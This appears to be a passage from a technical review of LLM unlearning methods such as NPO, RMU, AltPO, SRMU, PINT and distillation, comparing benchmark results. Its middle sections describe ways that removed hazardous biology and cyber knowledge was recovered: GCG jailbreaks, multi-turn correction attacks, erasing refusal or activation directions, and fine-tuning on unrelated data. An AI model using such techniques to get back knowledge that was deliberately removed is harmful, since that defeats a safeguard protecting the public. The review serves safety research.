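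Fan and colleagues' explanation for the strongly memorized answers is less convincing. They argue that a high $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ makes NPO's weight small, but the weight depends on the ratio of $\pi$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which starts at 1 however strongly the model has memorized the answer. The measured differences are better evidence than this argument.

These are their scores for forgetting 5% of the authors, averaged over five runs on Llama-2-7B-chat. The "Refusal" method trains the model to say it doesn't know.

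| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Refusal | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The p-values of 0.79 and 0.99 are both far above the threshold, so the gap between them means little. The last column is more worrying. With NPO, the model's answers about authors it was supposed to remember overlapped half as much with the right answers, while model utility fell by only 0.05. SimNPO was only slightly better. Its advantage was clearer on MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles and books. On the books, the score for retained knowledge fell from 67.0 to 48.3 with SimNPO and to 23.7 with NPO.

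SimNPO is still used, but the name doesn't always refer to the same procedure. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes it as having no explicit retain objective, while Fan and colleagues add one to the loss above. Such a term can matter a great deal, as it does for gradient ascent, so results from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

### AltPO: adding alternative answers

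NPO and SimNPO train the model on what not to write about Montenegro, but their forget terms don't favour a sensible sentence over nonsense. Fan and colleagues noticed that some of NPO's replies repeated the same text. DPO with refusals also trains the model on what to write instead, but Mekala and colleagues argue that a stock refusal is so unlike the model's usual answer that training has to change the weights drastically.

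Their method, AltPO (alternate preference optimization), puts a plausible false answer in the preferred place. The program shows the original model a forget question with its answer and asks for a version with different facts, such as "Montenegro writes romance". It draws five of these for each question. With $y_a$ for an alternative, $y_f$ for the forgotten answer and $(x_r, y_r)$ for a retained question and answer, the loss is

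$$L_{\text{AltPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_a \mid x_f)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_a \mid x_f)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_f \mid x_f)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_f \mid x_f)}\right)\right] - w_r\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y_r \mid x_r)\big].$$

To measure whether output on the forgotten authors makes sense, Mekala and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini whether each reply was plausible and consistent with the question. They call the resulting score "forget utility". A wrong answer can score well, but gibberish and altered names count against the model. The table shows results for forgetting 10% of the authors:

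| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Forget utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forgotten authors | 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00004 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

NPO does almost as well as AltPO on TOFU's own two measures, but the judge accepted only a fifth of NPO's replies. This weakens the claim that NPO gives sensible output, although NPO still did far better than gradient difference. The one-fifth figure is uncertain because Mekala and colleagues give NPO 0.52 for the same task in another table. AltPO's remaining errors were mostly small changes to names.

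When Mekala and colleagues trained only on the alternative answers, without the loss term for the forgotten answer, the replies still made sense but forget quality fell below one in a billion. Learning new answers therefore did not displace the old ones. With both terms in place, forget quality was 0.06 with one alternative per question, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten. Training on a single alternative also teaches the model to state one falsehood with confidence, whereas several leave it less certain.

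AltPO's replies are fluent but still false, so Mekala and colleagues suggest filtering out answers the model is unsure of. The method also requires a forget set of questions and answers. The research papers used to remove hazardous biology knowledge don't have that form, so a developer would first have to adapt the method to them.

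## Representation misdirection and preference-based removal compared

RMU scrambles a model's activations, while preference-based methods only make certain answers less likely. When the task is to forget a small set of invented facts, some preference-based methods leave the model writing and reasoning better than RMU does. On hazardous subjects, however, the preference-based method NPO has usually damaged text and reasoning more than RMU, although the results depend heavily on how the experimenters tuned each method.

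Three studies from 2026 applied both families of methods to the same models. Diamant and colleagues, who used safe expert-level questions to show that RMU harms performance on ordinary biology, also attacked the unlearned models with jailbreaks. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) tested unlearned models in conversations. The third study, by a single researcher, examined six published checkpoints of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

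Each row of the table compares RMU with NPO on one model in one study. In the first four rows, arrows point from the original model to the unlearned one. In the last two, they point from the unlearned model to the same model after an attempt to recover the knowledge.

| Measure | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Forget score (WMDP biology) | Zephyr-7B, Diamant and colleagues: 65.9 → 31.7 | Zephyr-7B, Diamant and colleagues: 65.9 → 25.3 |
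| General knowledge (MMLU) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Pan and Wang: 57.4 → 55.2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Pan and Wang: 57.4 → 27.7 |
| Readability of answers to unrelated questions | Zephyr-7B, Chen and colleagues: hard to tell from the original model's | Zephyr-7B, Chen and colleagues: clearly degraded |
| Reasoning (MATH-500) | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Wang, Fan and colleagues: 93.8 → 72.9 | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Wang, Fan and colleagues: 93.8 → 0 |
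| Knowledge returned by a jailbreak (WMDP biology) | Llama-3-8B, Diamant and colleagues: 25.0 → 28.1 | Llama-3-8B, Diamant and colleagues: 29.5 → 54.2 |
| Knowledge returned by unrelated fine-tuning (WMDP biology) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, six-checkpoint study: 28.1 → 69.5 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, six-checkpoint study: 26.8 → 49.3 |

The results in the table can't be combined into a ranking because the studies used different targets, retained data and recovery tests. Xu and colleagues conclude in their survey that these choices affect the reported outcome. In the last two rows, RMU withstood the jailbreak far better than NPO but regained far more of the knowledge after fine-tuning.

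### Six checkpoints of Llama-3-8B-Instruct

Scale AI, a data company, published the RMU checkpoint, and the research group OPTML published the other five. One of these used NPO, one used gradient difference, and one used IDK-AP, which trains a model to say it doesn't know. The other two used RMU and NPO, each combined with ILU, which is meant to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning. All six had unlearned WMDP's biology, on which the original model scored 73.2%.

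The researcher first checked whether the models still knew the answers but were refusing to give them. Earlier work had traced refusals to a single direction in a model's activations, so removing that direction should bring back any answers hidden behind a refusal. The test worked properly only on the RMU checkpoint with ILU. Its refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 0%, but its WMDP score did not recover, and the confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 points. The NPO checkpoint was too incoherent to count refusals meaningfully. IDK-AP refused 0% of harmful requests, compared with 98% for the original model, a side effect that neither WMDP nor MMLU measures.

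The researcher then removed the average shift that unlearning had caused in the activations on biology prompts. The informal 2024 study of Zephyr had used the same step to restore much of the accuracy lost to RMU. Here it raised RMU's score from 28.0% to 53.9% and NPO's from 26.6% to 56.4%, while MMLU scores stayed about the same. Removing random directions produced no significant recovery. The NPO result is surprising because NPO's loss sets no target for activations. But NPO's 56.4% was the best score from 16 combinations of layer and averaging method, and the model still wrote incoherent text.

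The largest recovery came from fine-tuning on GSM8K, the school-level arithmetic problems, which could hardly have retaught the models any biology:

| Checkpoint | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 → 69.5 | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0 → 57.8 | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 → 49.3 | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2 → 44.3 | 54.7 → 57.1 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 → 40.4 | 47.3 → 41.1 |
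| Gradient difference | 26.4 → 54.1 | 24.9 → 54.7 |

The RMU model regained about 92% of the accuracy it had lost, and the NPO model about 48%. The smaller recovery could mean that NPO removed more of the knowledge, or that it damaged the model too badly for the model to express what it still knew. The NPO model's output supports the second explanation, since it was incoherent whatever the prompt, even though the model scored 54.6% on MMLU. The gradient difference model's gain is weak evidence that it recovered biology knowledge in particular, because its MMLU score rose by 30 points at the same time.

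A higher score did not always mean that the model could explain its answer. The researcher read the RMU model's explanations on questions where an intervention had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The explanation supported the answer in 40% of cases, didn't support it in 23%, and contradicted it or was incoherent in 37%. For RMU with ILU, the shares were 47%, 10% and 43%.

As a control, the researcher graded explanations for questions that the model had answered correctly throughout. With RMU, 37% of these explanations contradicted the answer or were incoherent, compared with about 6.7% for the original model. RMU therefore damaged the model's explanations even where its multiple-choice answers were stable.

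The samples were small. All the percentages match counts out of 30, so the comparison is probably between 11 explanations and 2. A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, but the true rate for RMU could be from about 22% to 55%. The main grading covered only the two RMU checkpoints, so NPO has no comparable figure. One person did the work as a short project on one model, using checkpoints that different groups had tuned differently.

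### Jailbreaks and retraining

Diamant and colleagues attacked each model with an improved version of GCG, the automated search for jailbreak strings, which needs the model's weights. They also used two conversational attacks, Crescendo and DIA, which don't. The third column of the table gives the score under the most successful attack:

| Model and method | WMDP biology | Under attack | MMLU | Safe biology questions |
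|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1 | | 60.1 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 26 |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 36 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 29 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9 | | 58.7 | 98 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 57.6 | 47 |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 42.3 | 26 |
| Zephyr-7B, SimNPO | 45.6 | 41.4 | 47.4 | 67 |

On both models, attacks recovered the least knowledge after unlearning with RMU. On Llama, RMU and SimNPO do equally well on the standard test, but an attack recovered most of the knowledge after SimNPO and almost none after RMU. The fine-tuning results contradict Diamant and colleagues' description of RMU's result as robust erasure. A better explanation is that RMU scrambles the model's activations, so the gradients GCG relies on do little to guide its search.

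NPO's weakness also matters less to a company that keeps its weights private. Neither conversational attack raised the NPO-trained Llama model's score above 25.3%, and the better one reached only 27.2% on the Zephyr model. Only GCG extracted much from either model.

Which method preserves more unrelated knowledge depends on the model. NPO kept more of the MMLU score than RMU did on Llama, but much less on Zephyr. In the cybersecurity tests on Llama, an extreme case, RMU stayed at about 26.6% under attack, but its MMLU score had dropped to 23.0%. The model could no longer answer questions on any subject, so its resistance to attack is not meaningful. NPO still answered 77% of the safe cybersecurity questions, compared with 25% for RMU, but it had also forgotten less. It scored 36.2% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, down from the original model's 44.4%.

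Many of the lowest scores in these tests probably don't measure knowledge. A score of 24.67% recurs for different methods, models and prompts in this study and in Pan and Wang's. With 1,273 biology questions, that is 314 right answers each time, as one would expect if the models chose the same letter for every question.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports another measure of resistance to prompts, the adversarial compression ratio. This is the length of an answer divided by the length of the shortest prompt found that makes the model write it. If the shortest prompt found for a 20-token answer has 10 tokens, the ratio is 2. A lower ratio means the answer is harder to extract. On Zephyr, RMU lowered the ratio for biology and cybersecurity more than NPO did. Neither method was meant to remove chemistry knowledge. RMU left the ratio for chemistry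 close to the original model's, whereas NPO tended to reduce it.

Retraining is a harder test for both families. In *RepSelect* (2026), an attacker retrained unlearned models for ten passes over the data, in four combinations of model and subject. The table gives the highest score during retraining, where a lower score means that less of the unwanted behaviour returned:

| Setting | NPO | SimNPO | RMU | No unlearning |
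|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.137 | 0.164 | 0.161 | 0.164 |
| 2 | 0.133 | 0.165 | 0.141 | 0.165 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| 4 | 0.134 | 0.135 | 0.048 | 0.142 |

NPO did slightly better than RMU in three settings, but most of the behaviour still returned. RMU did much better in the fourth. The attack targeted the method that *RepSelect* proposes and was weaker than ordinary fine-tuning, so these figures may overstate how well all the older methods hold up.

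### Conversations

Users often question a chatbot's first answer, and Pan and Wang tested whether this brings back forgotten knowledge. They asked unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr WMDP's biology questions. When an answer was wrong, they told the model so and asked again. In a stricter version, the program also removed the first answer from the options. In a third version, they only asked the model to reconsider, whether or not its first answer was right.

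A model guessing at random would get 25% of the questions right on its first try. With its first answer excluded, it would get a third of the remaining 75% right on a second try, for a total of 50%.

| Model and method | First answer | Told it was wrong | Told, first answer excluded | Asked to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 66.9 | 83.0 | 83.1 | 65.5 |
| Llama, NPO | 24.9 | 69.7 | 70.2 | 47.8 |
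| Llama, RMU | 26.9 | 31.9 | 53.8 | 26.8 |
| Zephyr, original | 62.8 | 81.5 | 81.9 | 55.3 |
| Zephyr, NPO | 24.7 | 54.3 | 69.2 | 25.1 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 32.1 | 39.8 | 55.8 | 29.2 |

NPO's scores of about 70% are well above 50%, so both NPO models still retained much of the biology. Asking the NPO Llama model to reconsider nearly doubled its score. With the first answer excluded, RMU's scores are within about three points of what guessing would give, given its slightly higher starting score.

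Pan and Wang attribute RMU's stability to rigid behaviour rather than to deeper erasure. When told that an answer was wrong, the RMU model changed it only 17.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the NPO model and almost every time for the original Llama. They also found that training with a higher learning rate, which strengthens unlearning, made the preference-based models similarly resistant to correction, with answer changes falling toward zero.

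The NPO results also need caution, because Llama's NPO model scored only 27.7% on MMLU, close to guessing on every subject, before the correction. The second turn may have restored its general ability to answer multiple-choice questions as well as its biology knowledge. Repeating the correction test on MMLU would separate the two effects.

Pan and Wang also tested how a conversation affects a model's answers to later, unrelated questions. A program asked the model several questions, confirmed or corrected each answer, and then asked it one MMLU question. Llama's RMU model scored about 61% after a conversation on sociology, compared with 55.2% after no conversation, but 23.0% after one on WMDP's biology. Zephyr's RMU model also fell, from 54.3% to about 25%. Llama's NPO model scored about 32% after a conversation on biology, better than the RMU model, but only 34% to 36% after one on sociology,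 far worse than the RMU model.

This is the effect of an irrelevant virus name on a larger scale, and it extends to written answers. In *RA²* (2026), RMU's free-text answers to general questions had a 49% overlap with the original model's, which fell to 28% when text from WMDP came before the question. A simple filter found none of the RMU answers empty, extremely short or highly repetitive, but it checked at most 32 tokens per answer.

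RMU's good single-question scores therefore overstate how well it would work in a chatbot. A student who asks about a virus and then about history in the same conversation may get useless answers to both questions. In these tests, starting a new conversation would have fixed the problem for RMU but not for NPO. Pan and Wang used only multiple-choice questions, so the effect on longer replies could differ.

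### Combined scores on invented authors

Preference-based methods do better on TOFU. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, compared eight methods there, with 27 tuning runs for each. Their memorization score rises as a model shows less knowledge of the forgotten authors. The privacy score uses four attacks that try to detect whether particular texts were in the training data. The utility score combines TOFU's own measure of retained knowledge with the fluency of answers about the forgotten authors. The last column is the harmonic mean of all three:

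| Method | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forgotten authors | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

SimNPO ranks first, with RMU a close second. RMU suppressed memorization more than SimNPO did, but this isn't an advantage under the strict standard of unlearning, because a model never trained on the authors scores only 0.31 for suppression. RMU, NPO and AltPO all overshoot that score. When a model does unusually badly on certain texts, an observer can tell that someone tried to remove them, which lowers the model's privacy score.

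The ranking depends on how the scores are combined. Without the privacy score, the harmonic means would be 0.68 for NPO, 0.53 for RMU and 0.48 for SimNPO, the reverse of the published order. A developer removing knowledge of weapons might reasonably ignore privacy, but one answering a deletion request could not. Dorna and colleagues warn that different ranking schemes give very different results. They also chose each method's settings without looking at privacy, because in practice a developer would have no retrained model to compare with, so other settings may give better privacy scores.

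RMU's low utility score may reflect garbled text more than lost knowledge, because the score includes how fluently the model writes about the authors it was made to forget. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) used the TOFU measure alone on Llama-3.2-3B and found almost no difference between RMU and NPO. After the model was made to forget 1% of the authors, utility was 0.495 with RMU and 0.500 with NPO.

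Gupta and colleagues' main finding was that neither family hid the facts well. Under attack prompts written by another model, all four fine-tuning methods they tested, including RMU and NPO, leaked almost as often as the model with no unlearning. The exact rates deserve less weight than this general result. A response counted as a leak if a judge model rated it above 0.2 out of 1, and these ratings closely tracked word overlap with the right answer. Even a model never trained on the facts would show some overlap, and the experiment had no such model as a control. A human reviewer agreed with the judge in seven of ten cases. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) presented the work to a wider audience in November.

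### Do preference-based methods read and reason better?

The claim is closest to true for methods that train the model to give a replacement answer. When Mekala and colleagues tested unlearning of facts about invented authors, AltPO and DPO with refusals gave sensible replies more often than NPO did, but the test did not include RMU. NPO's reputation for readable text comes mainly from comparisons with gradient ascent, which is a very low standard.

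NPO has performed worse than RMU on hazardous subjects. It has damaged the model's text on every subject, whereas RMU's text breaks down mainly when the forgotten subject appears in the conversation. In the larger reasoning model that Wang, Fan and colleagues tested, NPO destroyed the ability to solve mathematics problems, while RMU only weakened it. SimNPO, AltPO and DPO have been tested much less on reasoning, so NPO's failures can't be assumed to apply to all preference-based methods.

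On harmless questions close to the forgotten subject, preference-based methods sometimes do better than representation misdirection, but usually when they have forgotten less. On Zephyr, SimNPO answered 67% of Diamant and colleagues' safe biology questions, against 47% for RMU, but it still answered 45.6% of the hazardous ones. A fair test would compare the methods at equal forgetting, which isn't possible with a single checkpoint of each.

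The forget sets may explain part of the difference between TOFU and WMDP. On TOFU, the retain set has the same question-and-answer form as the forget set, so it can preserve the form of an answer while NPO changes the facts. For hazardous biology, NPO penalizes whole passages of normal scientific English. If the retain set is Wikipedia text or a database of facts, it contains few examples of good answers to biology questions.

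RMU seems to need the opposite, a retain set that differs clearly from the forget set. A comparison that uses the same retain set for both families can therefore put one at a disadvantage, even though it looks fair.

RMU did badly when the task was to forget books. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that, on the books part of the MUSE benchmark, RMU scored 14.9 for retained knowledge, against 46.4 for RMU-LAT, a version of RMU with adversarial training. RMU also showed more knowledge of the books it was meant to forget (10.9 against 6.0), though it reproduced slightly less of their text word for word. The retained material concerns the same fictional world as the books, which may be why RMU could not separate the two.

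### How much depends on tuning

Results for the same method on the same model differ so much between studies that tuning can matter more than the choice of method family. Pan and Wang's version of NPO with a KL retain penalty left Zephyr with an MMLU score of 23.6%. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* reports 55.8% for Zephyr after a method with the same description, about one point below RMU. Both models scored close to 25% on WMDP, so the extra damage to Pan and Wang's model came with very little additional forgetting.

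RMU's results vary in the same way. Llama-3-8B models unlearned with RMU scored 62.5% on MMLU in the six-checkpoint study, 55.2% in Pan and Wang's, and 40.2% in Diamant and colleagues' biology test. Diamant and colleagues used the published checkpoints for Zephyr but tuned RMU and NPO themselves for Llama. They give RMU's $\alpha$ as 5. If this is the retain weight in RMU's loss, it is far below the 350 to 1,600 that Li and colleagues used, and would help explain why RMU damaged Llama so much more than Zephyr.

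Settings can also be too weak. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* scores methods by multiplying forgetting by retained knowledge, after correcting both for guessing. RMU raised this score from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral-7B but by only 0.01 on Olmo3-7B, and did not change it on Llama-3.1-8B (0.29) or Qwen2.5-7B (0.30). In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, RMU with other settings cut Llama-3.1-8B's biology score by more than half, while its MMLU score fell by only two points.

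In another part of that evaluation, both RMU and NPO counted as "no-op", meaning that the training had hardly changed the model. The fluency of their text was unchanged to two decimal places, so ranking by readability alone would have placed these runs among the best, although they had removed almost nothing.

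## Methods that try to avoid the costs

Earlier methods for reducing RMU's side effects each changed one part of its training. Adaptive RMU scales the target's length, ELM trains the model to write fluently about the forgotten subject, noise-based training makes single trigger words less disruptive, and R²MU protects mathematical reasoning. Nobody has shown that any of these methods deletes the knowledge.

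Four newer methods take other approaches. SRMU changes the shape of RMU's target, and PINT changes what the forget loss measures. Both are mainly meant to spare related knowledge, though PINT can also make the output more readable. Distillation gives the model new weights, and GRAM separates dangerous knowledge from the rest during pretraining. These two are meant to address hidden knowledge. The experiments with these methods did not include reasoning models, so R²MU is still the main attempt to protect reasoning.

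### Choosing which dimensions to disturb

RMU gives every entry of an activation a random target value, whether or not the entry relates to the forgotten subject. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* proposes SRMU (Selective Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which gives large target values to entries that are more active on forget text than on retain text. The aim is to unlearn a subject even when forget text and retain text overlap, where RMU does badly.

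The program first averages the activations at the target layer over forget texts, giving $v_f$, and over retain texts, giving $v_r$. Of the three importance formulas in the paper, the best was

$$I = \log\!\left(1 + \frac{v_f}{v_r + \epsilon}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The formula needs positive averages, so the program presumably ignores the signs of the activations. It then divides $I$ by its largest entry, so that the most important entry gets a 1, and draws a vector $V$ whose entries are randomly $+1$ or $-1$. The target for forget text is $c\,V \odot I$, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The retain term is the same as RMU's.

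Suppose the averages are $(3, 1)$ on forget text and $(1, 2)$ on retain text. The importances are $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ and $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$, which become 1 and 0.29. With $V = (1, -1)$ and $c = 10$, the target is $(10, -2.9)$.

SRMU is less selective than its name suggests. An entry with an importance of zero gets a target of zero instead of its original value, so the loss changes that entry too. The published algorithm also computes the importances only once, before training, so every forget token has the same target, as in RMU.

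The paper tests SRMU on Zephyr with two retain sets, Wikipedia text and harmless text on the same subjects as the forget set:

| Retain text and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.7 | 44.8 | 58.5 |
| Wikipedia, RMU | 28.8 | 28.0 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia, Adaptive RMU | 25.3 | 26.7 | 55.0 |
| Wikipedia, SRMU | 28.5 | 25.8 | 57.1 |
| Same subjects, RMU | 48.5 | 41.1 | 51.9 |
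| Same subjects, Adaptive RMU | 49.3 | 37.7 | 51.2 |
| Same subjects, SRMU | 38.3 | 37.1 | 52.5 |

With Wikipedia text, SRMU hardly differs from RMU. With overlapping text, it lowers the biology score by 10 points more than RMU does at a similar MMLU score. But the biology score is still 13 points above guessing, MMLU has fallen by six points, and on cybersecurity SRMU beats Adaptive RMU by only 0.6 points. The paper's claim that SRMU "remains effective" under overlap is too strong.

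The importance formula seems to matter more than the random signs. Without the formula, the MMLU score fell to 51.7%. When the formula was kept but the signs were replaced with random numbers between 0 and 1, the model scored 56.7% on MMLU and 27.6% on WMDP, almost the same as the full method. These comparisons used Wikipedia text, so they don't show which part helps when the texts overlap.

All the results are multiple-choice scores for one model, so they don't show whether SRMU's output is readable or whether fine-tuning brings the knowledge back. SRMU probably garbles text as RMU does, since the training still pushes all forget activations toward a single vector.

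### Removing the link to the next token

A model can recite a passage it is meant to forget only if its activations carry information about the next token. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) therefore introduces PINT (Prefix-representation Independence of the Next Token), which trains the model to remove that information without requiring all the activations to be the same.

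For each of $m$ positions in a batch of forget text, the program records the final-layer activation $z_i$ and the token $x_i$ that follows. It then builds two tables of similarities. In the first, $K_{ij}$ is close to 1 if $z_i$ and $z_j$ are near each other and close to 0 if they are far apart. In the second, $L_{ij}$ is 1 if the next tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. The forget loss is a standard measure of dependence, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion:

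$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{m^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH).$$

The matrix $H$ subtracts the row and column averages. The loss is high when positions with the same next token have similar activations, and low when the two tables are nearly unrelated. The retain term is like RMU's, but acts at the final layer.

Suppose a batch has four positions, two followed by "historical" and two by "romance". If the model maps both "historical" positions to one point and both "romance" positions to a distant one, HSIC is 0.25. RMU would move all four to the same point, which makes HSIC zero. HSIC is also zero if each of the two points has one "historical" position and one "romance" position. The activations still differ, but they don't help predict the next word. This is why Shkabrii and colleagues describe collapse to a single point as only "the most extreme way to achieve independence".

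They also prove an inequality that links the two losses. For the similarity measure they use, it amounts to

$$\text{HSIC} \;\le\; \frac{p_{\max}}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert z_j - c\,u\rVert^2,$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the share of the most common next token and $\sigma$ sets how near two activations must be to count as similar. The sum is RMU's forget loss. If all activations are close to $cu$, they are also close to one another, so the entries of $K$ are nearly equal and cannot reflect the pattern in $L$. A small RMU loss therefore guarantees a small PINT loss. The reverse doesn't hold, since two distant points can give an HSIC of zero while the RMU loss stays large. The inequality applies RMU's loss to the final layer, though. In practice RMU acts on an earlier layer, and later layers could magnify whatever differences remain.

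A second result connects HSIC to what the model can recite. Let $\text{EM}$ be the share of forget positions at which the model's first choice is the right token, and $\text{EM}_\perp$ the share it would get right if the next tokens were drawn at random from the forget set, which is about 0.01 on TOFU. Then

$$\text{EM} - \text{EM}_\perp \le C\sqrt{\text{HSIC}}.$$

The factor $C$ is larger when nearby activations lead to different predictions. It can grow during training, but in the experiments it never grew enough to cancel the fall in HSIC.

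The same result shows why strong forgetting with PINT makes text less readable. The next tokens include words such as "was" and "a" as well as the facts, so full independence would also reduce the model's accuracy on grammatical words to the level of guessing. A developer who wants readable answers has to choose a forgetting strength too weak to produce full independence.

The printed samples fit this account. When asked about the themes of an invented author's books, a weakly unlearned model still named the correct themes. With moderate forgetting, the answer began "au, su, reader, dis inquirin'", and with strong forgetting it was empty. Many other answers at the moderate setting were fluent but false, like those of a model never trained on the authors. In a test that removed only 1% of the authors, PINT changed a father's occupation from florist to actor.

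PINT's clearest advantage over RMU is that it better preserves related knowledge. Shkabrii and colleagues taught a 1-billion-parameter model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, assigned so that neither fact gave a clue to the other. They then tried to make it forget the occupations of 256 people but keep their majors. Both methods reduced accuracy on occupations to about 12.5%, the level of guessing. Accuracy on majors fell from 99% to 97% with PINT but to 19% with RMU, even after the researchers had tuned RMU's layer and other settings. Questions about a person's occupation and major contain the same name, so a name that triggers RMU's vector would disrupt both answers. The test doesn't measure readability because every answer was a single token.

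Shkabrii and colleagues also compared PINT with six other methods on eight benchmarks, using about 2,400 settings. They scored each method by the best trade-offs it reached between forgetting and general performance, with 1 meaning complete forgetting and no loss of general performance. PINT averaged 0.95 and no other method exceeded 0.90. But on WMDP they used retain texts about general biology and computing, although Li and colleagues had already found that RMU works better with Wikitext. On a set of news articles, every method, including PINT, reduced the model's general performance by at least a third before the model answered questions about the forgotten articles as badly as a retrained model.

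PINT also worked on a much larger model, Llama-3-70B. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 53.0% to 27.6%, while MMLU fell by only 0.2 points. This test did not include RMU.

Two tests measured hidden traces of the forgotten material. In the first, a probe trained on retained text recovered fewer forgotten tokens from PINT's activations than from any other method's. The second used a 2.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had added random noise to some of its pretraining inputs. This training leaves the model's gradients on those texts slightly aligned with the noise. PINT made the alignment undetectable for 48 of the texts while keeping 91% of the model's general performance, compared with 63% for the best competing method.

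The noise test examines more than the model's answers, but it uses a noise pattern rather than facts. Shkabrii and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning the model on some forgotten facts brought back others, which is the test that RMU failed. PINT's loss depends only on the final-layer activations, so earlier layers may still hold the knowledge.

### Copying the outputs into a new model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether perfect outputs would be enough to make unlearning last. They trained a small model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a second model, the "oracle", on the English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's next-token probabilities almost exactly in both languages. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, on the same oracle outputs.

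When they fine-tuned all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it quickly. The other two learned it slowly, at about the same rate. The result was similar when the capability to be forgotten was multiplication and division.

Models with the same outputs can relearn at different speeds because different weights can produce the same outputs, and further training starts from the weights. Suppose a model's output is the product $ab$ of two weights, and relearning should raise it to 5. In a suppressed model, $b = 5$ holds the knowledge and $a = 0$ blocks it. In a model that never had the knowledge, $a = 0$ and $b = 0.1$. Both models output zero. With the loss $\tfrac12(ab-5)^2$, the gradient for $a$ is

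$$(ab - 5)\,b,$$

which is $-25$ for the suppressed model and $-0.5$ for the other. One update with a learning rate of 0.02 raises $a$ to 0.5 and 0.01 respectively, so the outputs become 2.5 and 0.001. The suppressed model is already halfway to 5, because training only had to remove the block.

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another's outputs. If a developer applies unlearning to a model and then distills it into a student with random starting weights, the student cannot inherit hidden knowledge from the old weights. Lee and colleagues did this after RMU, gradient difference and MaxEnt, which makes the model as uncertain as possible on forget text. The students relearned the removed knowledge much more slowly than the models they had imitated, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model retrained on filtered data.

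The student also copies the faults of unlearning. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the original model with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, skills it was supposed to keep, compared with 80% for MaxEnt. Distillation also protected the RMU version less well against relearning than the MaxEnt version. If an unlearned model writes gibberish about viruses, a student trained on that output presumably will too. Distillation therefore makes hidden knowledge harder to recover, but it doesn't repair readability or reasoning.

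A cheaper version, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), damages the unlearned weights $\theta$ instead of replacing them:

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. With $\alpha = 0$ the weights stay the same, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the student starts from scratch. Distillation then repairs the student, in most runs until it regains 95% of the performance it was supposed to keep. A larger $\alpha$ slows relearning but lengthens the repair. In the small language and arithmetic models, the strongest setting matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute.

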